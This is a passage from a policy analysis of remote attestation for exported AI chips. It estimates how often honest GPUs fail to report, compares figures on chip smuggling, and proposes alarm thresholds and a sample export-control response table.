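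Nvidia does penalise some customers. Huang told the Senate that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after somebody blocked inspections of some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Cutting off a customer for blocked inspections, without proof of diversion, is very close to the rule in nuclear safeguards. A customer can avoid that penalty by allowing inspections, but cannot always prevent a cable fault from stopping a report. The industry's objection therefore leaves room for penalising a refused inspection, even if it rules out penalising a missed report.

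Nvidia's way of doing this should worry the customers the industry says it is protecting. The company decides privately whom to stop supplying, and it has not published how many days without a report would put a neocloud at risk of being cut off or how a customer could appeal. It also has reasons to be lenient with large buyers and strict with small ones. An honest operator in Malaysia might well prefer a published government rule, with a grace period and a right of reply, to a supplier's discretion.

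Foster wants to go further than either. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect.

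## How often honest chips fail to report

Whether to act on a missing report depends on the share of attestations that a large, honest GPU fleet completes on time, and nobody appears to have published that figure. If 99.9% of daily reports arrive on time, the site in Malaysia, with its 1,000 chips, misses one a day. If 99% do, it misses ten, and officials who followed up each one would spend most of their time on faults.

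The nearest evidence comes from companies and universities that run GPU clusters and count the faults that interrupt their work. Those counts are a poor match for attestation failures, because a memory error can crash a program on a chip that could still sign a report, and a working chip can't send a report if the building's router is broken. The counts help only after identifying which faults would prevent a chip from reporting.

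### Chips and servers that break

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. They searched the system logs for error codes from Nvidia's driver, then matched the errors with failed jobs and server downtime.

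An A100 server ran for 154 hours on average between serious errors, and an H100 server for 292 hours. Returning a server to service took 0.88 hours on average for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s. The share of time that a server is usable is then

availability = time between errors / (time between errors + repair time)

which gives 154 / 154.88, or about 99.4%, for A100 servers and about 99.3% for H100 servers. At those rates, 6 or 7 of the 1,000 chips in Malaysia would be out of service at any given moment. The share unable to report is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that every serious error takes down the server. In fact, almost half of the jobs that met a fault in the links between A100s carried on.

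Most of these gaps are short. If a verifier asked each chip for a report once a day and retried any failed requests a few hours later, it would miss few reports. But some gaps last longer. On one Delta server, a small processor that runs a GPU's control functions hung, and the server took 23 hours to come back.

Few of the chips failed permanently. Over the whole study, Delta's operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with faulty memory. That is about 0.45% of chips a year, the figure that Avellar and Grunewald use to argue that data centres already replace chips routinely. At that rate, the Malaysian site would replace four or five chips a year. But the estimate rests on only six replacements, and the H100s' rate was about twice the A100s'. Delta's H100s were also new and lightly used, whereas a company that trains AI models would use them much more heavily.

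Figures from companies are higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which needed vendor repair. This is consistent with the Delta figure, because a hardware failure can be a dead drive, fan or network card as well as a dead GPU. A failure in one of those other parts can take a server offline with eight healthy chips inside it, so an operator may have to explain why working chips didn't report.

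*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Among the 678 interruptions it lists, the most common cause was faults in the chips' own memory, at 23%. A chip with a memory error can often still sign a report. Maintenance, reboots, operating-system faults and broken switches or cables together caused another 23%, and these would probably stop a whole server from reporting for a time.

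*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the GPU cluster management company Lablup, covers 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 63 servers. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Two were GPUs that dropped out of their servers, and two were servers that nobody could reach over the network. The rest, such as errors in the links between chips, would not necessarily have stopped a chip from reporting. The report also reproduces ByteDance's breakdown of failures across more than 10,000 GPUs, in which lost GPUs, lost network cards and unreachable machines make up about 14%. On these three records, between about a seventh and a quarter of the faults that operators log would stop a chip from reporting.

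The table scales the figures to the Malaysian site, assuming that its 1,000 chips sit in 125 servers of eight.

| Event | What the source measured | Expected at the Malaysian site in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator replaces a GPU (Cui and colleagues) | 6 among 1,056 chips, over 146 to 895 days | 4 or 5 chips |
| GPU drops out of its server (Lablup) | 2 among 504 chips in 55 days | 26 chips |
| Server becomes unreachable (Lablup) | 2 among 63 servers in 55 days | 26 servers |
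| Maintenance, reboot, system or network fault interrupts a server (Salpekar and colleagues) | 23% of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 24 servers |
| Any hardware failure, if IBM's figure counts servers (*ReviveMoE*) | 2–5% a month | 30 to 75 servers |

The close match between 26 and 24 servers is partly luck, since Lablup's figure is based on two events and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Still, an honest site of this size should expect a server to stop reporting about every two weeks, usually for hours.

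A single GPU that fails can leave a record much like that of one stolen from a running server. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines faults at a German academic computing centre in which the driver suddenly lost contact with a GPU, known as the GPU "falling off the bus". The centre's staff had recorded seven such faults, five of them with complete data. In all five, some or all of the GPU's readings vanished as the fault began, with little or no warning in its temperature or power use. Other GPUs in the same server can keep reporting throughout. The lost readings were for maintenance, but attestation requests normally go through the same driver, so they would probably fail too.

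The lack of warning matters because officials might ask an operator for signs that a chip was already failing, and only some faults leave them. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict four kinds of GPU fault at ByteDance. It typically gave 17 to 36 hours' warning of the faults it caught, depending on the kind, but it caught only a third of the faults of one kind and four-fifths of another. A log that shows a chip overheating the day before it failed is therefore decent evidence of an honest failure, but the lack of such a log isn't evidence of a dishonest one. Some of ByteDance's optional monitoring readings also disappeared for days at a time, so gaps in a record can come from the monitoring itself.

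Honest failures also cluster on a few bad machines. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. Operators excluded some of those servers only because they were slow, so the count covers more than failures to report. But the seven GPUs lost in Germany also came from only three machines. A server that drops out, returns and drops out again is therefore probably faulty. An average failure rate will be too low for a site with several such servers and too high for a site with none.

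New chip models fail more often than mature ones. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 newly introduced AI chips, on which availability rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last, about four months later. At the Malaysian site, those rates would put 137 chips out of use in the first month and 17 in the last. Most of them might still answer a challenge, since a chip can be unfit for training but able to sign. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern with AMD's MI350X chips at Meta, where the failure rate of training jobs has more than halved from its peak. An agency that based its expectations on a mature model would see a surge in alarming reports whenever exporters began shipping a new one.

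### Whole sites that go quiet

When all 1,000 chips stop reporting in the same minute, the likely cause is the building's power or network. Server faults rarely explain this, though the fleet studies cover them much better than power or network failures.

Delta provides a little evidence. Over about two and a half years, its operators announced eight outages of the whole system, and none began with a GPU. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. A file-system fault doesn't necessarily stop chips from reporting, so six of these outages, or two to three a year, could have stopped every chip from reporting. A commercial data centre with backup generators and two network providers should do better than a university, but these records don't show by how much.

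Equipment inside the building is more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that each month 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches fail, and 0.051% of the switches have a critical error or crash. If each of the 125 Malaysian servers reported over one such link, a link would fail about once every 14 months and stop eight chips from reporting. With four servers to a rack, a switch would fail about once every five years and stop 32. Either failure would affect only a small part of the site. Alibaba's figures don't cover the line from the building to the internet, which every report to an outside verifier has to use.

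Sun and colleagues found that 13% of the maintenance tickets at ByteDance's cluster concerned the facility or its environment. These faults, such as a loss of cooling, can affect many servers at once, but the ticket counts don't show how many chips each fault affected.

A whole country can also lose its connection. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, repairs took about five weeks. Malaysia has many cables and a land connection to Singapore's network, so a cut there would more often reroute traffic than stop it. The chips would still respond, though perhaps too slowly to establish their location. In either case, an agency could easily check whether other companies' machines in the country were affected on the same day.

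### Failures in the checking system

Sometimes the chip works correctly and the fault is on the verifier's side. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing (a mode that protects a customer's data while the chip processes it), shows that each check depends on two Nvidia services. One reports whether Nvidia has revoked any of the five certificates in the chain (two from the GPU and three from the driver). The other supplies the approved measurements for the firmware and driver versions in use.

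If either service is down, a properly signed report can't pass. Suppose the Malaysian chips each attest once a day, at evenly spread times, and the revocation service fails for three hours. The verifier would be unable to check 125 chips, all of which would pass on a second attempt that evening. A verifier should therefore record "could not check" separately from "checked and failed". Otherwise, an outage in California could leave an operator with 125 failed reports on file.

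The list of approved measurements can also lag behind an official update. If an operator installs a new driver on all 125 servers on the night of its release, the whole site may be sending anomalous reports by morning. The publisher can prevent this by releasing the measurements before the software. Nobody seems to have measured how often the software comes out first, either.

Certificates carry a bigger risk, because one expiry date can cover every device of a model. This happened to Google's Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television. Phone apps check a Chromecast's certificate before they connect to it. On 9 March 2025, a certificate partway up the chain expired after ten years (Gülen, 2025), and Google's own apps refused to work with second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices around the world, though nothing in the devices had changed.

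According to the security company Bitdefender, the error message called the Chromecast an "untrusted device" and suggested outdated firmware as a possible cause. Many owners would naturally respond to this message with a factory reset, and Google had to warn them against it because they might then be unable to set the device up again. Google began sending out a repair several days after the expiry and expected the rollout to take a few more days. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* quotes Google's condition that a device "must be connected to receive the update". Google (2025) edited its support notice as late as 20 March, eleven days after the expiry, and the notice sent owners who still had set-up problems to customer support.

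An AI chip could fail in the same way. Nvidia's chain includes a certificate for the chip model, and if it expired, every chip of that model, at every site, would send a failed report on the same day. An exporter who saw only the Malaysian site would suddenly have reason to suspect 1,000 genuine chips. An agency that received results from many countries would recognise the cause within hours, because unrelated operators can't all have tampered with their chips at once. The verifier can also read the certificate's expiry date, so it can report "expired" separately from "revoked" or "forged".

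The repair might be easier than Google's, since the model certificate comes from the driver and a new driver could include a new certificate. It would still miss chips that were switched off, so a chip stored in a warehouse during the repair would fail its check when installed months later, when people may have forgotten the incident.

The fleet studies don't record how often Nvidia's services fail. The closest GPU equivalents are the bugs listed in Nvidia's release notes for Fleet Intelligence, such as the one that produced duplicate serial numbers.

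### Chips that are absent for good reasons

Other chips go missing or change during ordinary business. Lablup's cluster held three of its 63 servers as spares. At that ratio, the Malaysian site would have 48 spare chips, which would not report for months if the operator kept them switched off. Repairs can also take a healthy chip out of service for a long time. *SIGMA*'s operators found that the chip vendor's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly they got servers back. A server waiting for a part might be in the operator's building or at the vendor's depot in another country. If someone switched it on at the depot, its location would be unexpected.

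When a vendor replaces a dead GPU, the old chip stops reporting and one that isn't in the site's records starts reporting. Spares also change which chips are connected to each other. Meta keeps a few GPUs on standby to take over when others fail. If the Malaysian site had interruptions at Meta's rate and each one brought in a standby server, its set of connected chips would change about twice a week. The real figure would be lower, because many servers return to service after a reboot, but a verifier that flagged every new combination of chips would still raise many false alarms.

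Some sites will never report. A bank or defence contractor may run its chips on an air-gapped network, with no internet connection. An operator may leave confidential computing off. The verifier in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* runs inside a protected virtual machine that this mode provides, so nothing at that site would request a report from the chip. A company may sell old servers to another Malaysian firm, which wipes them and installs its own software. All of these can be lawful, and the fleet studies don't measure how common they are because they count only the chips that a cluster is using.

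### What nobody has measured, and how to recognise each cause

Nvidia is best placed to fill the main gap in the data. Its Fleet Intelligence already runs a daily attestation on the chips that support it, so the company could publish the share that succeed and break down the rest by cause. An agency most needs to know how many honest chips go more than a day, a week or a month without reporting, because a rule with a grace period depends on these long gaps. Averages would not show them. The studies here cover only the two ends of the range: typical repairs of an hour or two, and the few chips in a thousand each year that never return. Servers waiting for vendors fall somewhere in between, and there could be many times more of them than chips that never return.

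In the table, a length marked "unmeasured" is an estimate from how the fault works.

| Cause | Class of signal | Typical length | Chips affected | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU falls off the bus | Missing | Hours, until a reboot; unmeasured | One | Same chip signs a fresh challenge after the reboot |
| GPU dies | Missing | Permanent | One | The dead chip, with a serial number that matches the records |
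| Server crash, reboot or maintenance | Missing | About 1 to 2 hours on average at Delta, 23 in one case | Four or eight | System log and fresh reports from the whole server |
| Server waits for a vendor's repair | Missing | Days to weeks; unmeasured | Eight | Repair ticket, and confirmation from the depot |
| Power or network failure at the site | Missing | Hours to days; unmeasured | All at the site | Provider's outage notice; other tenants offline too |
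| International cable cut | Missing, or valid but slow | Days to weeks; five weeks in Tonga | All in a region | Same trouble at unrelated companies |
| Expired certificate | Failed | Several days or more for Chromecast | Every chip of a model | Expiry date; same failure at unrelated sites |
| Verifier's service is down | Missing or failed | Hours; unmeasured | All chips due for a check | Service logs; a second attempt passes |
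| Firmware newer than the approved list | Anomalous | Until the list catches up; unmeasured | Every updated chip | Publisher confirms the measurement |
| Storage or spares | Missing | Months; unmeasured | A batch | Chips sign when somebody switches them on |
| Air-gapped site | Missing | Permanent | All at the site | Physical count |
| Security mode switched off | Missing or anomalous | Until the operator turns it on | A server or a site | Valid report after the change |
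| Repair swap | One missing, one anomalous | Permanent | One to eight | Invoice that lists both serial numbers |
| Sale within the country | Missing or anomalous | Permanent | A batch | New holder confirms receipt, and the chips report from there |
| Rewired cluster | Anomalous | Permanent | Eight to thousands | Operator's change record; every chip still signs from the site |

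## Setting the threshold for an alarm

An honestly run site of 1,000 chips will have a server stop reporting about every two weeks and will permanently lose four or five chips a year. If every gap in reporting raised an alarm, most alarms would be false, but if an alarm required proof of theft, there would hardly ever be one. The right threshold depends on how many chips smugglers take, how many chips stop reporting for innocent reasons, and how much harm a mistaken response does.

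### Four levels of result

A verifier needs a standard way to pass on what it found. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, propose one to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Their document is a working draft, due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless they renewed it, and not a finished standard. The verifier gives a separate result for up to eight aspects of a device, such as its identity, its hardware and the software in its memory. Each result is a number that falls into one of four levels:

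- **none**, when the verifier makes no claim
- **affirming**, when it vouches for that aspect of the device
- **warning**, when it has a concern
- **contraindicated**, when it considers the device untrustworthy in that respect

If more than one level applies to the same aspect, the verifier must assign the worst one. The levels correspond only roughly to the three classes of signal.

| Signal | Level in the draft | Reason |
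|---|---|---|
| Missing report | None | The verifier has no evidence to judge |
| Verifier's own service is down | None | The draft has a code for a verifier malfunction |
| Failed signature check | Contraindicated | The cryptographic check on the evidence failed |
| Valid report, unrecognised software in memory | Warning | The verifier can't vouch for the software |
| Valid report, firmware that the verifier ought to recognise but doesn't | Contraindicated | The hardware or firmware may not be genuine |
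| Valid report from near Hong Kong | Possibly affirming throughout | None of the eight aspects covers location |

The last row shows a serious gap for export control, because a genuine chip with approved software could get a perfect result while running in China. Voit and colleagues allow later documents to add aspects, so an export agency could define one for location. A reply quick enough to rule out China would count as "affirming", a slow reply as "none", and a reply that placed the chip in China as "contraindicated".

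The levels also don't measure how suspicious the holder is. An expired certificate would probably count as a failed cryptographic check, so an expiry like the Chromecast one would make every chip of a model contraindicated on the same day. That would justify refusing a connection, but not accusing an owner of smuggling. An operator who installs an official update before the verifier's list includes it could get a warning or a contraindicated result, depending on whether the new code counts as software or firmware.

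The scale handles missing attestations better. Under the draft, relying parties are to treat insufficient evidence as if the verifier had made no claim, so a missing attestation doesn't count for or against a chip. An agency that wants to act on one has to estimate for itself the probability that someone has diverted the chip.

### How many silent chips are stolen ones

As an illustration, suppose that 100,000 exported chips are due to report, about as many as Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers, and that smugglers have taken 500 of them (0.5%). Of the smuggled chips, 450 (90%) don't report, and the other 50 still seem to report from the right place because someone extracted their keys. The remaining 99,500 chips are with their proper holders, but some of those don't report either.

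Let *d* be the share of chips that smugglers have taken, *s* the share of those that are silent, and *h* the share of honest chips that are silent. Then

share of silent chips that smugglers took = *ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*h*)

If the agency waits long enough for operators to finish every repair, the only silent honest chips are dead ones. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, 0.0375% of chips die in a month, or 37 of the 99,500 honest chips. Adding the 450 silent smuggled chips gives 487, of which 92% are smuggled. If the agency waits less time, or if many honest chips are in storage or waiting for a vendor, perhaps 2% of honest chips are silent. That is 1,990 honest chips alongside the 450 smuggled ones, and the smuggled share falls to 18%.

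| Chips that smugglers took | Honest chips that are silent | Silent chips, stolen | Silent chips, honest | Share of silent chips that smugglers took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0375% | 450 | 37 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 0.0375% | 45 | 37 | 55% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |

The same silent chip can therefore be almost certainly stolen or almost certainly innocent, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

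The 92% also applies only when the agency first starts checking, because it compares all the chips that smugglers have ever taken with the honest chips that died in one month. Once the agency has worked through the backlog, only newly silent chips appear on the list. If smugglers take 0.5% of the fleet each year, they take about 42 chips a month, and about 37 of those go silent. About 37 honest chips also die each month, so a newly silent chip is about as likely to be dead as stolen.

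Whether 18% or 92% is high enough depends on what the agency plans to do. Let *G* be the good it does by acting against a stolen chip, and *L* the harm it does by acting in the same way against an honest one. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the chip is stolen is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

A private letter takes up an hour or two of an honest operator's time. If that harm is a hundredth of the good that a letter does when the chip is stolen, the agency should write whenever the chance of theft is above 1%, including in the 2% case. If halting an honest company's chip does ten times as much harm as halting a stolen one does good, the chance has to be above 91% to justify a shutdown. The most favourable row in the table barely passes, and a newly silent chip at 50% does not. A cloud company and an export agency would put different values on *L* and *G*, but publishing a policy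 would at least require them to state those values.

### Estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken

The lowest current estimate of chip diversion comes from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson who put it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Jensen Huang had said the year before that there was no evidence of any diversion, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

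Nvidia did not show how it reached the figure, but it mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries. If there are 20 million, half of one percent is 100,000 chips. The largest US prosecution, over servers made by Super Micro, involves about 80,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's figure could therefore be roughly right as a count of the chips prosecutors say were smuggled. It would still be a poor estimate of *d*, because it leaves out chips whose smugglers have not been caught.

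Even the court cases don't give a single count of chips, because the number ordered can be several times the number delivered. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* puts the number of US prosecutions at roughly six. In one of them, The Wire China reports, Hao Global initially agreed to buy over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 believed, under the plea deal, to have reached China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in a Florida case told the court that 400 A100s had reached China, and law enforcement stopped two further attempts. The Super Micro charges cover $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China.

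Researchers who look for smuggled chips in public records find very few. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also traced 50 shipments of chips worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, which would be around 450 chips at the same price. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

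Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300s, a recent Blackwell model, in China Telecom's network through a monitoring program that data-centre operators install. People outside the network can often reach the program, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. The finding is good evidence that a large state-owned company has restricted chips, but it can't support an estimate of the total number of restricted chips, because nobody knows how many operators leave the program exposed.

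The larger estimates of smuggling come from models. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from repeated simulations of two smuggling routes, with uncertain inputs drawn at random each time. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they buy. As a separate check, the report counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, where sellers claimed a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It describes that data as patchy and probably unreliable.

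Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the total on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each was likely to sell. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so newer chips count for more. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

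US officials think that more than 115,000 restricted chips have reached China, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. This fits Epoch's estimate but does little to narrow it.

Much of Nvidia and Epoch's disagreement is about undetected smuggling. If court cases cover 0.5% of chips, and that is a quarter of all smuggled chips, then 2% of chips are smuggled, which is not far from Epoch's 3%. Using 3% in the earlier calculation, with 2% of legitimate chips silent, raises the smuggled share of silent chips from 18% to 58%.

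However, neither figure describes the chips that would report. Epoch's 3% is a share of all AI computing power, including chips that never left the United States. Smugglers are also less likely than honest companies to enrol their chips. The smuggled share of enrolled chips might well be under 0.5%, even if the smuggled share of all exports to the region is far higher.

### Different thresholds for different buyers

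Smuggling is also very uneven. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If all 50,000 missing GPUs were smuggled, they would make up 37% of Megaspeed's chips, and a silent chip there would have a 96% chance of being smuggled, even if 2% of the honest chips were silent. The gap may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Huang says Nvidia has counted every one of its GPUs, and Epoch's model allows that none of the missing chips went to China.

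An agency could set a lower threshold where smuggling is more likely. The United States already does something similar for licences. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the November rule covers five countries that "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". But a threshold based on country would burden every honest company in Malaysia because of a few dishonest ones.

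Facts about the buyer are a fairer and probably more informative basis for setting the threshold. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a Bangkok company called OBON bought about $2.5 billion of servers that went on to China. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. That is a reasonable defence of selling to start-ups, but a weaker argument for ignoring missing attestations after the sale. A company that has bought ten times as many chips as it can power should get its first letter sooner than one with a finished building and a power contract.

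### Three misses in a row

An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to wait until a chip has missed several reports in a row. Suppose that every honest chip misses 1% of its daily reports, and that one miss makes no other miss more likely. The chance of missing three particular days in a row is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so the rule would produce about 37 alarms. One official could deal with them by telephone.

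But real misses come in clusters, because chips share cables, switches and buildings. Suppose instead that the fleet occupies 100 sites of 1,000 chips, and that each site loses its internet link for three days once a year but otherwise reports perfectly. Each chip now misses 3 of its 365 reports, or 0.8%, slightly fewer than before. But those misses fall on three consecutive days, so 100 broken links cause the rule to raise 100,000 alarms, about 2,700 times as many as before.

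The average miss rate is therefore almost useless for predicting how many alarms a rule will raise. An agency that tested its rule on that average would expect 37 alarms but could get 100,000. To set a threshold properly, it needs data on long and simultaneous gaps, which the fleet studies lack.

### Counting incidents instead of chips

The remedy is to group chips that go silent at the same time and ask one question about the group. If the agency treats the 100 broken links as 100 incidents, it will write 100 letters and get back 100 outage notices. In a footnote to their IAPS report, Brass and Aarne similarly suggest that regulators would probably prefer to monitor groups of chips that share, for example, a buyer or shipping company.

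Grouping silent chips by building, model or reseller reveals different causes. Chips in the same building share a cable, and chips of the same model share certificates. Chips from one reseller may have nothing else in common. Suppose a reseller supplied 2% of the fleet, and 300 chips across the region go silent in a month. About 6 of them should have come from that reseller. If 60 did, the agency has a strong reason to ask about the reseller, even though none of its customers has enough silent chips to attract attention.

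Grouping by seller matters because much of the trade is in small lots. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a college student with 6 chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If smugglers take 300 chips from a site of 1,000, the loss is obvious, but 6 chips missing from a small office can look like one broken server.

The verifier should not rely on the operator to define the groups, because the operator could spread a loss over many invented compute zones in Fleet Intelligence. Delivery addresses and measured network routes would be harder to manipulate.

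Grouping could also hide a theft if the agency closed the whole incident as soon as the site came back online. When 940 of the 1,000 Malaysian chips resume attesting after the cable break, the incident should stay open for the other 60. A power surge might destroy several chips at once, but 60 would be very unusual, and the operator would still have the broken chips to show the agency.

### Letting the evidence build up

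Each further day of silence is more evidence that a chip is gone, but treating each day as independent evidence overstates how much. In the example of 100,000 chips, 450 are stolen and silent. On the first day, 1% of the honest chips, or 995, also miss their report. If misses were independent from day to day, only 10 of those would also miss the next report. Some faults last, so it is more realistic to assume that half of the honest chips still silent on one day are silent the next.

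| Days of silence | Honest chips still silent, if misses are independent | Share stolen | Honest chips still silent, if half carry over each day | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 31% | 995 | 31% |
| 2 | 10 | 98% | 498 | 47% |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | Nearly 100% | 249 | 64% |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | Nearly 100% | 62 | 88% |
| 7 | Fewer than 1 | Nearly 100% | 16 | 97% |

An agency that wrongly assumed faults were independent from one day to the next would be 98% sure after two days, when it should be only 47% sure. When faults last, it needs a week to reach 98%.

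Waiting also stops helping after a while. Suppose 200 honest chips are in servers waiting a month for a vendor's repair. They will still be silent on days 7, 14 and 21, so the stolen share of silent chips cannot rise above 450 out of 650, or 69%, until the repairs finish. A longer grace period removes short faults from the list, but it can't separate a stolen chip from one in a repair queue, so the agency has to ask.

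Statisticians call this kind of rule a sequential test, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The agency estimates the probability that a chip is stolen and updates the estimate with every report or missed report. If the estimate rises above an upper limit, say 90%, the agency escalates the case. If it falls below a lower limit, say 1%, the agency closes the case. Otherwise it keeps collecting evidence. A fresh signed reply from near Singapore would normally bring the estimate below 1% at once. This improves on a fixed grace period because clear cases end early and doubtful ones get more time.

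The same idea catches slow losses from a site. An operator who sells three chips a month will never set off an alarm that requires five missing chips in one month, but he will have sold 36 by the end of the year. The agency can catch him by keeping a running total. Each month, it counts the chips at the site that reached 30 days of unexplained silence that month, subtracts one to allow for ordinary hardware failures, and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. An alarm follows when the total passes four. The operator who sells three a month reaches totals of 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm comes in the third month, after nine chips. At an honest site of 1,000 chips, with four or five hardware failures a year, the total would stay at or near zero.

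The honest site will still set off the alarm if a single server with eight chips spends five weeks at a vendor's depot, because the total jumps to 7. Operators therefore need a way to declare absences in advance, and the depot has to confirm them, since a smuggler could declare absences too. A larger site would also need a larger allowance.

### What a day of waiting costs

A grace period does little harm if the agency only wants to recover the missing chips, because they can reach Shenzhen the same day. It does more harm if the same buyer is still receiving shipments. According to Epoch AI, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors trace to China in the Super Micro case got there in April and May 2025, an average of about $8 million a day. At that pace, a 10-day grace period would let through about $84 million of servers, and a 30-day one about $250 million. The least disruptive remedy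 is to shorten the grace period only for buyers with pending orders, since holding one delivery for a few days does less harm than a penalty.

The Super Micro servers would not have set off an alarm that depends on chips ceasing to report. Prosecutors say the servers went on to buyers in China instead of being installed in Thailand, so they would probably never have sent a report from the declared site. For chips like these, the alarm should be based on the date by which the buyer promised to install them. A buyer who keeps postponing that date should have to explain why before the next shipment leaves.

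An alarm also needs to have an effect. The Business Times reports that shipping records examined by the New York Times show more than $800 million of AI technology containing Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025, when Nvidia says Megaspeed was already on the no-sale list. A better threshold would not have helped, because the shipments continued after the decision had been made. The policy therefore has to name who carries out each step and who can stop a delivery.

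The sample policy below is for export control, and its numbers are illustrative. An agency should run the rules for several months without sending any letters, see how many alarms honest sites produce, and then revise the numbers. The policy should count only chips that can attest, or every H100 would appear on the list of missing reports. A treaty body worried about short training runs would need shorter grace periods. None of the steps penalizes a site for failing to report. The policy does not deal with operators who deliberately fake a cable fault.

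| Signal | Grace period | First question | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier could not complete its checks | Until the service recovers, plus one day | Did the verifier log a malfunction? | Repeat the checks; record nothing against the operator |
| One chip or one server goes silent | 7 days | Do the other chips in the building still report? | Put it on a monthly list; the operator explains by day 30 |
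| At least 5% of a site's chips go silent together | 3 days, or 1 day if the buyer has an order pending | Are other customers of the same network or building offline? | One letter for the whole site; notify BIS on day 10 |
| Site comes back but some chips do not | 3 days after the site returns | Where is each missing chip? | Keep the incident open until the operator accounts for every chip |
| Running total of unexplained losses passes the limit | None | How did the operator explain the earlier losses? | Review the site's records and arrange a count |
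| Chips have never reported | 30 days after the promised installation date | Does the buyer have the space and power to run them? | Hold the next shipment until the chips sign a fresh challenge |
| Reports fail at unrelated sites on the same day | None | Has a certificate expired? | The chip's maker repairs it; operators do nothing |
| Reports fail at one site only | 1 day, for a second attempt | Does a fresh challenge pass? | If not, find out which machine sent the reply |
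| Valid report shows firmware that is not on the approved list | 14 days | Has the publisher released an update? | Ask the operator to install a listed version, then repeat the check |
| Valid reply becomes too slow to show the location | 14 days | Did other traffic from the site slow down too? | Try other landmarks, then ask about network changes |
| Valid reply places the chip in a restricted country | None | Are the landmark's recorded address and clock correct? | Notify BIS the same day and hold all shipments to the buyer |
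| One key answers from two distant places at once | None | Are both landmarks' recorded addresses correct? | Stop accepting the key and ask the operator to produce the chip |

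## Whether violators gain by feigning a connection failure

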